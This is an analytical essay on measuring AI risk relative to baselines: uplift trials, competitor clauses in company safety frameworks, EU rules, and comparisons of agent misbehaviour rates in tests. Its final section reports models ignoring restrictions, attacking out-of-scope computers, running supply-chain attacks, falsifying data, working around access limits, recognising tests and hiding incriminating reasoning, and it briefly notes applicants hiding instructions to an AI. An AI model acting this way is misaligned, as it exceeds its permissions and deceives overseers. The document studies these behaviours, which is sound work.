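Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. Outside experts who questioned the model had also found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trial contributed to the stricter classification of Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter classification.

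Statistical uncertainty also justified the caution about Opus 4. If the ±13 points are the standard deviation among about nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the limit. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider.

The 2.53 is a ratio of the grades given to participants' plans, and a grade of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of carrying out the plan. Every plan contained at least one critical failure, so if Anthropic had counted only plans without one, the count would have been zero in every group and the ratio would have been undefined.

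Amazon has since run a larger trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people with a little relevant education to write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They defined in advance who counted as a non-expert, what a plan had to cover and what would count as a material improvement over public tools. The experts who graded the plans did not know which participants had used the model. Some AI-assisted plans received high marks for the quality of instruction in several fields, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological one. High marks alone do not establish uplift, because people may reach a similar standard without AI.

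The trial also tested whether AI helps people improve an existing plan. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This comparison is weaker than the one between separate groups because the group that never had the model did not return for a second day. Part of any improvement could therefore come from the extra day of work.

### The ceiling on the ratio

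A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a trial's ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the control group's success rate. Anthropic's internet group scored 25% on average, which made the maximum ratio 4. No model could have reached Anthropic's upper limit of 5, which would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic gave an alternative limit of 0.8 for "raw uplift". If this means the difference between the two scores, no model could have reached that limit either, because the difference could not exceed 0.75.

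The following invented results show how the ratio and the difference can point in opposite directions.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | Undefined | 30 points |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 25% | 100% | 4 | 75 points |
| 40% | 100% | 2.5 | 60 points |

Under Anthropic's limits, the system in the second row, which adds 4 successes per 100 attempts, would add significant risk, but the system in the last row, which adds 60, would be acceptable. An easier task or a more capable control group lowers the highest possible ratio of success rates, so a developer could pass the test without having a safer model.

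When nobody in the control group succeeds, researchers can still report the difference in success rates between the groups. They can also measure progress through smaller steps, as Hong and colleagues did when they found the AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps. But progress on small steps is weaker evidence of whether anyone would complete the whole task.

### From a ratio to expected events

To turn a ratio into expected harm, an assessor has to put back the factors that cancelled. Suppose one serious attempt in 1,000 would succeed without AI, and the ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task applied to a whole attempt. Both assumptions and the two numbers of attempts in the table are invented.

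| Attempts per decade | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0142 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.42 |

The ratio is the same in both rows, but AI adds one success in about 2,400 years in the first and one in about 24 years in the second. The trial's interval for the ratio is 0.74 to 2.62, so with 1,000 attempts, AI's effect could range from preventing 0.26 successes per decade to adding 1.62.

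Informed people disagree about the number of attempts. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people whom a powerful AI could equip, and the researcher David Manheim, who points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism. AI might also encourage more people to try, an effect that a trial with paid volunteers cannot detect. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate by a factor of 1.42, expected successes would rise by a factor of 2.84.

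The ratio may also change at later stages that the trial leaves out. Suppose 100 people make an attempt without AI, 5 complete the first stage and 2 of those complete the second. With AI, 15 complete the first stage, a ratio of 3. If the ten extra people are less skilled and only one of them completes the second stage, three people succeed instead of two, and the ratio for the whole attempt is 1.5. If AI also helps with the second stage, the final ratio could be higher than 3.

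The results also leave out severity. Gupta and colleagues used only scenarios with at least 100 casualties, but an attack that harms 100 people and one that harms a million would each count as one success.

A limit such as 2.8 therefore depends on beliefs about absolute risk. Tripling the chance of success might be tolerable if there is one hopeless attempt in a century, but not if there are many competent ones. Anthropic says it is unsure how the measured uplift translates into the real world and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. The trial measures one of that model's uncertain inputs, but the developer still has to assume the others.

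### MARIA: comparing an AI system with the process it replaces

Most organisations that adopt AI want to know whether it will make more mistakes than the people who do the work now, but they often do not know how many mistakes those people make. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for such cases. The name stands for marginal risk assessment without ground truth, where ground truth means the correct answers. Marginal risk here is the difference in risk between the new system and the process it replaces.

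In one example, an organisation has two people score each application it receives. If the scores differ by more than a set amount, a third person decides. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two reviewers with an AI system, but nobody knows which past decisions were right.

MARIA uses three kinds of measurement in place of the missing answers. Predictability covers whether a system gives the same score when it is given an application again or in different words. Capability covers performance on standard tests, speed and agreement with human reviewers. Interaction dominance covers how systems perform against each other in games with simple rules, for instance which one can persuade the other.

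Chen and colleagues tried the first two kinds. They report, without giving figures, that human and AI reviewers were consistent with themselves, but that the AI agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. They also assume that the existing process is tolerable and that AI brings no new kind of risk that overwhelms the safeguards. The second assumption needs separate testing, because they found that applicants could hide instructions to the AI in the text of their applications.

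Consistency alone is weak evidence of safety, because a program that approves every application is perfectly consistent. Agreement is more useful, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how much evidence it can provide.

Suppose a human and an AI system each approve or reject the same 1,000 applications, and they disagree on 60. One of them must be wrong in each of those 60 cases. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases add equally to both error counts. Even without knowing which decisions were correct, we can therefore conclude that the AI made at most 60 more errors than the human and at most 60 fewer.

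An expert who examines only the 60 disagreements can find the exact difference. Say the AI was wrong in 20 of them and the human in 40. The AI then made 20 fewer errors, however many they made together. The ratio remains unknown because it depends on the shared errors:

| Cases where both are wrong | AI errors | Human errors | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 50 | −20 | 0.60 |
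| 200 | 220 | 240 | −20 | 0.92 |

The shared errors behave like a hazard missing from a nuclear risk model, which leaves the difference correct but not the ratio.

High agreement does not show that either reviewer is good, because an AI trained on the organisation's past decisions may repeat the organisation's mistakes. Chen and colleagues warn that their agreement measures may not be valid in that case. Nor does low agreement show that the AI is worse. If two human reviewers both overrate the same 100 applications out of 1,000 and judge all the others correctly, they agree every time, but an AI that made no mistakes would agree with each of them only 90% of the time. The AI could therefore be better than the human reviewers even though it was found to agree with them less than they agreed with each other.

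*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to the evaluation of tenders. In 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower for a human and an AI system than for two humans. The paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse and may be slightly better. But if about 10% of decisions were inconsistent under each arrangement, and each case gave one independent decision, the difference would have a random error of about 6 points in either direction, so the new arrangement could be several points worse. The rate of inconsistency also does not measure how many decisions were wrong.

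Agreement between the AI and the human also helps little with rare errors. An organisation would need about 30,000 cases with no disagreements to show with 95% confidence, from agreement alone, that the AI's error rate exceeds the human's by at most 1 in 10,000.

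## Company policies and EU rules: which baseline AI risk is compared with

The uplift trials compared people who had an AI system with people who had only the internet. By 2026 few people face that choice, because someone who cannot get help from one model can usually try another. A developer can therefore compare a new model with the models already available, one competitor's model, its own previous model, or a world without modern AI.

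The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Suppose 5.5% of would-be attackers would succeed with a new model. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Success under the baseline | Risk ratio of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 1% | 5.5 |
| The developer's previous model | 3% | 1.8 |
| One competitor's model | 4% | 1.4 |
| The most helpful model available from anyone | 5% | 1.1 |

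The invented model's added risk is significant compared with the internet alone but acceptable compared with any of the AI models, under the limits Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4 (acceptable up to 2.8, significant from 5).

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes marginal risk as a generally sensible measure but competitors as an unusual baseline. European transport regulators also compare a new system with existing ones, but they require it to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. It is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

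### The debate about openly released models

Marginal risk became a common idea in AI policy through a dispute about open models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer cannot recall the model once it is released. In 2024 some people wanted governments to restrict these releases because of the harm they might enable.

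Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in a 2024 paper that the relevant question was how much an open model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. They concluded that research was not yet good enough to answer it for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also looked at this added, or marginal, risk and advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them for now.

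Comparing AI with the internet was useful because some warnings had listed dangerous things a model could explain, with no check on whether a search engine would turn up the same information. But an open model stays available permanently, so the next developer can include it in the baseline, and the developer after that can include both models. Developers thus came to use the method to compare their AI with other companies' AI rather than with the internet.

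### Company policies that refer to competitors

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to other companies' models.

| Company and date of the framework | Wording |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Might lower its safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" |
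| OpenAI, April 2025 | Could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers uplift beyond other tools, including "currently available open-weights models" |
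| Amazon, February 2025 | Looks for uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Google DeepMind announced its framework in a post by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), which it updated in April 2026.

The first three companies use the comparison to decide how much protection a dangerous model needs. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use it earlier, to decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Read literally, Meta's wording would apply differently to two equally capable models. Only the first to appear could "uniquely enable" an attack, because the attack would already be possible without the second. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

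Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for their clauses. Both argued that if a competitor offers an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on their own model do little to reduce the total risk.

### When relaxing safeguards leaves total risk unchanged

A company that relies on this argument has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. If it overestimates the competitor's capabilities or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, it may relax its own when it should not.

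Such mistakes are likely, since companies struggle to judge even their own models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Companies know less about a competitor's model, and the competitor may keep some of its safeguards secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which could make such judgements more reliable.

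A mistaken judgement can also be self-fulfilling. If company A wrongly believes that company B has weak safeguards and relaxes its own, B can then correctly cite A's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

Even with perfect information, the total stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three:

- Attackers know that the less protected model exists and can help them.
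- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

An invented example shows how much the first two matter. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 70 would first try company A's well-known model while 30 would first try company B's. Only A has effective safeguards. Some of the people A's safeguards stop then try B's model, and the rest give up.

| Share of blocked people who switch to B | People who get help while A keeps its safeguards | People who get help if A drops them | Ratio |
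|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 93 | 100 | 1.08 |
| Half | 65 | 100 | 1.5 |
| None | 30 | 100 | 3.3 |

Company A's safeguards are useless only if everyone they stop switches to B. An attacker could always use another model, but the effect on risk depends on how many actually would. The third condition could also fail, since two models with different strengths might together help someone whom neither could help alone.

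The argument is even weaker for accidents. Nobody seeks out a model that gives harmful health advice, so A's safeguards protect its users regardless of what B does. If A has 90 million users and B has 10 million, relaxing A's safeguards to B's level increases the number of people exposed to bad advice from 10 million to 100 million.

Additional models also raise the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such a loss of control. A second model with the same chance would roughly double the risk, and several escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

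### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. "High" capability significantly increases an existing way of causing severe harm, while "Critical" capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat without precedent. The section on marginal risk, added in April 2025, applies when another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements on these conditions:

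- The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and it shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's clause on rival releases applies only if a rival has released a similar model without comparable safeguards, and it requires OpenAI to keep its own safeguards at a higher level. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

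That last requirement may be easy to meet. If the rival blocks 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still be more protective. The limit on overall risk is therefore the most important condition, but the framework does not define how large an increase would be "meaningful".

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models, among other factors, in the more routine decision of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this decision, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence it without OpenAI announcing this publicly.

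OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework, but it had not changed the wording on competitors by September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with Californian and EU rules and said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. On 18 August it announced a rewrite, prompted by the Hugging Face breach and the cyber capabilities of its Astra model. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber capability.

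OpenAI's actions in August went in the opposite direction from the competitor clause. It paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for training its most capable models. Constantin reports that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required, so a rival without it could do the same training with a sixth less computing. None of the frameworks gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for comparing safeguards with other companies', but Williams and colleagues think companies may be worried about it.

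### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, mainly addressed absolute risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy listed the measures needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed Anthropic to pause if the company could not put them in place in time. It allowed an exception because of competitors only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cases where another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

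Anthropic restructured its Responsible Scaling Policy in Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, describes a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on several developers. If one of them paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

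In the policy, Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic must still report on absolute risk. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report that assesses, for each type of threat, the risk that remains after its safeguards. The report must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry as a whole to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution, it must also explain:

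- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and how this affected its assessment
- what benefits it sees in keeping its models or developing more advanced ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the marginal argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust is an independent body that elects some of the directors.

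These duties require Anthropic to explain and consult, but no level of absolute risk by itself obliges it to stop. The policy also defines marginal risk analysis as accounting for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which assumes that Anthropic's decisions don't affect those risks. This assumption may be reasonable for an open model already in circulation, but it is harder to defend for a competitor that is watching Anthropic while deciding what to release.

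In an appendix, Anthropic commits to do more in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has a significant lead in developing a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their level of protection. Neither commitment applies if the race is close and at least one competitor with such a model cannot make a strong safety case. For cases the appendix does not cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

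The policy also uses more than one baseline to define dangerous capabilities. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the test is whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best models of 2023. For less advanced weapons, the test is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but the policy doesn't specify a baseline.

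For automated AI research, one criterion compares the rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly to the work. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it constant, it is twice as fast as it would be without them but no faster than the historical rate. In July Anthropic clarified that such a case would not cross the threshold, because people would have good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

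### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also compares models with one another. A signatory can skip some assessment work, such as independent external evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk. To qualify, the new model must not introduce materially different ways for the harm to occur or score higher on relevant tests of dangerous capability, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk.

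Under the EU provision, the signatory must know enough about how the reference model works and how it is protected. A developer will most often be able to meet this requirement with its own earlier models. In general, a developer must also have already assessed the reference model's risks in full and found them acceptable. The EU provision therefore compares a model with one that has passed an absolute test, whereas the competitor clauses compare it with one whose safeguards are inadequate.

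The minor differences could still add up if each model accepted in this way could serve as the reference for the next. Requiring a full assessment of the reference model limits that danger.

The Code's security rules use a different comparison. They do not require a developer to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing it. According to Williams and colleagues, comparison with open models therefore seems permissible for security, but it is less clear whether companies may compare themselves with competitors when deciding on other safety measures.

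### How small increases accumulate

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, names the two main options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

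A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, but a post-AI baseline rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model. If each release raises the current risk by 10%, the risk after n releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original level.

| Number of releases | Risk ratio to the previous model | Risk ratio to the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 6.73 |

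The operator of the self-taxiing aircraft would have the same difficulty if it always compared the risk with its latest level. In AI, several companies also contribute to the increase. If five developers each release two models a year, and each release carries 10% more risk than the best model then available, the risk grows by a factor of 2.6 in a year, although each company has made only two of the ten releases.

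Limiting the size of each step would not slow the growth in risk, because a developer could replace one increase of 10% with two of 4.9%. The limit would have to apply to the combined increase from all developers over a period of time. For example, to keep total risk from doubling over ten releases, each release could raise it by no more than 7.2% on average.

Small increases from one model to the next are also very hard to measure. By the usual formula for the error of a ratio, researchers would need roughly 800 successes in one group and 900 in the other to distinguish a ratio of 1.1 from 1 with 95% confidence. The largest laboratory trial of AI assistance had nine successes in its main outcome. Ten successive increases by a factor of 1.1 compound to a ratio of about 2.6, which researchers could detect with only about 6 successes in one group and 15 in the other. A trial comparing the tenth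 model with the original baseline could therefore find an increase that ten separate trials, each comparing a model with its predecessor, would probably all miss.

The ICML paper warns that cumulative risk could become unacceptable even if each model appears safe when judged only by the risk it adds. Williams and colleagues distinguish this gradual process from a race to the bottom, in which one developer abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business. Competitor clauses make such a race easier because they let the least responsible company set the baseline for everyone else.

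### One developer's share of the total

Critics of marginal risk argue that several developers can each call their own contribution small while the total is unacceptable. They add that only about three to ten companies develop the most advanced models, depending on how one counts, so the average share cannot be far below the total. For example, a 10% chance of catastrophe divided among ten companies would be about 1% each, which few people would accept from any other industry.

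That arithmetic holds when the risks are small and independent. For larger risks, one more developer can add much less than a tenth, which makes the marginal figure even more misleading. In this table, ten developers each have the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the last column gives the difference in risk between ten developers and nine.

| Chance per developer | Total risk with ten developers | Risk added by the tenth |
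|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 65% | 3.9 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

The tenth developer adds the least risk in the last row, where each company is most dangerous, because a catastrophe is almost certain even without that developer. Any of the ten could truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, but if all ten stopped, the risk would fall from nearly 100% to zero. Each developer also adds less risk if the developers' risks have a common cause, such as a flaw in a training method they all use.

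Williams and colleagues draw a legal parallel with a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the worker's disease. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness they had all helped to cause. They suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, especially a company that recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards because a competitor had done so.

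Defenders of marginal risk can reply that a company controls only its own models. If an equally capable model is freely available, withholding another may change little, and the company may lose the influence and income it would have used for safety research. Anthropic adds that a pause by careful developers could leave the world less safe. Defenders can also argue that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, and Williams and colleagues agree that it generally is.

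Both replies are reasonable for a single decision by one company, if the other companies will act the same way whatever it does. They are much weaker as a general policy, because if every company reasons this way, each treats the others' risk as a fixed background, although together they create all of it. The risk one company adds is easier to measure, but a more accurate estimate of it still does not show whether the total is acceptable.

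### Fixed baselines and common thresholds

The ICML paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, provide more information about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline is the easiest of these. A developer could report that its new model is 1.1 times as risky as the best available model and 2.6 times as risky as 2023 models. The first figure estimates how much this release changes the risk, and the second estimates how much the risk has risen since 2023.

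A fixed baseline such as 2023 also has problems. Researchers will find it increasingly hard to recruit people who work as they would have without modern AI, particularly now that search engines include it. A developer may also object that a comparison with 2023 attributes to its model dangers that other companies have already created. This objection is fair when the baseline is used to judge one company's decision, but not when it is used to track total risk.

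Developers and governments also cannot tell from a fixed baseline when to stop. For that, they need a limit on total risk, as in the two-way test for nuclear plants. One proposal would replace the companies' differing thresholds with common minimum ones, so that no company could gain an advantage by setting a weaker threshold. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, these thresholds would be based on expected harm, which uplift trials alone cannot establish. For automated AI research, the threshold would be based on the observed rate of progress, which is easier to measure but is not a direct measure of expected harm.

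Someone also has to enforce the limit. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. It suggests that, in the meantime, standards bodies and auditors could do this under voluntary agreements. These reviewers would not need to know the exact probability of a catastrophe, but they would have to decide how much total risk to allow. None of the companies can settle that by comparing its model with another.

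## Comparing how often different AI models misbehave in tests

Uplift trials and competitor clauses mostly concern what people could do with a model's help. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. They sometimes ignore restrictions, delete data or attack computers outside their assignment. Developers test for such behaviour before release and report in the system card how often each model misbehaved.

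These rates do not predict how often a model will misbehave in use. Testers pick situations in which they expect models to fail, because a test that almost never produced a failure would need a huge number of runs to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns several times that its error rates do not represent average use, and explains that it lists scores for earlier models to show relative performance. Anthropic similarly described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly level with that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models.

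Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe misbehaviour tests as a way to compare models under controlled conditions. They add that the test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Each weakness can distort the ratio of two models' misbehaviour rates as well as the rates themselves.

### Five comparisons of the same two models

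Several tests of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, have produced very different results. In one, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models generated the simulated network's replies, so no real systems were at risk. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

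The exercises did not call for attacks on anyone outside them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was therefore 4.6 times Sol's. With about 500 runs per model, the 95% interval for this ratio would be roughly 3 to 7.

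OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation put the two models in the opposite order. Its researchers took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer on computers that were not part of the assignment. Sol attacked those computers in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

For a third comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 ordinary coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each produce its own version of that step. An automated monitor graded the results, flagging misbehaviour as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, a ratio of 0.47 with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.70.

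The table adds two more tests from the system card. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the one on falsified data.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Ratio of Astra to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking planted computers outside the assignment | 55.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% | 0.005 |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | 0.30 |
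| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | 0.47 |
| Supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% | 4.6 |

Astra behaved better than Sol in four of the five tests, but no single number measures the overall difference between them.

The absolute rates are just as sensitive to the set-up. OpenAI's system card also includes counts from AISI's supply-chain test. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The clearer instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30. Even the higher rate, 12%, is less than half the 29.2% that AISI published later that month.

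### When a test ratio carries over to use

Let t be a model's rate of misbehaviour in tests and u its rate in use. For two models A and B,

u_A / u_B = (t_A / t_B) × (u_A / t_A) / (u_B / t_B)

The ratio between two models' misbehavior rates in tests holds in use only if both rates shrink by the same factor. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of tests and model B in 20%. If both rates are 1,000 times lower in use, they are 0.01% and 0.02%, and the ratio is still 0.5. But if A's rate is 1,000 times lower and B's is 4,000 times lower, the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, and A misbehaves twice as often as B.

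The factors can easily differ, because a test contains a different mixture of situations from ordinary use. In this invented example, a restriction sometimes blocks a model's task, and the rest of the time the model has an ordinary task.

| | Model A | Model B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour when blocked | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Misbehaviour in ordinary tasks | 0.2% | 0.05% | 4 |
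| Tests, with 90% blocked tasks | 9.0% | 18.0% | 0.5 |
| Use, with 0.1% blocked tasks | 0.21% | 0.07% | 3 |

Model A misbehaves half as often as Model B in tests but three times as often in use. Between tests and use, A's rate falls by a factor of 43 and B's by a factor of 257. Each model still behaves the same way when restrictions block a task and when they don't, but the share of blocked tasks is different. A would be the better choice only where restrictions block more than about 1.5% of tasks. The risk ratio for TCAS changed between American and European airspace partly because the mix of situations differed there too.

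If one model misbehaves less often than another in every situation, it also does so under any mixture of situations, provided both models face the same one. The overall ratio of their misbehavior rates then lies between the ratios for the separate situations. Results for each situation are therefore more useful than an average. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords, so a company mainly worried about its passwords can't assume that Astra is safer. Users may also give a more capable model different work, in which case the two models no longer face the same mixture.

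OpenAI has checked whether its comparisons between models match how the models behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It examines 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts, collected from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13 cases, which is about as good as guessing.

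The researchers also tried the method that OpenAI later used for Astra's coding tasks. They took a representative sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply. This predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. That is a small sample, but if the cases were independent, random guessing would get at least 12 right less than once in 500 attempts. The poor result for difficult prompts is a good reason to doubt that a lower rate in a deliberately hard test means a lower rate in use. But that result concerns forbidden content in chats, and tests of agents might predict better or worse.

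### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it realises it is being tested, and two models may differ in how often they realise it. Suppose models A and B both misbehave in 10% of the runs they believe are real, and never when they recognise a test. If A recognises half of its tests and B recognises a tenth, A misbehaves in 5% of its tests and B in 9%. The relative risk of A compared with B is then 0.56, although both models misbehave equally often in real use.

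In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times as high. In 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

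If a model recognised that it was being tested in half of the runs, this could hide only about half of its misbehaviour, lowering a true rate of 0.34% to 0.17%. Test recognition could explain the whole gap between Astra and Sol only if Astra recognised nearly every test, usually without mentioning it. This is hard to rule out, because OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

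In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% before excluding the other tasks. Awareness that the models expressed in their reasoning therefore does not explain Astra's advantage. OpenAI also showed a model pairs of real and simulated work and asked it to identify the real one. The model chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

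Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Astra may have attacked in AISI's simulation because it had worked out that nobody could get hurt. AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of its result. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes its targets are simulated, the 29.2% and the ratio of 4.6 are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real targets.

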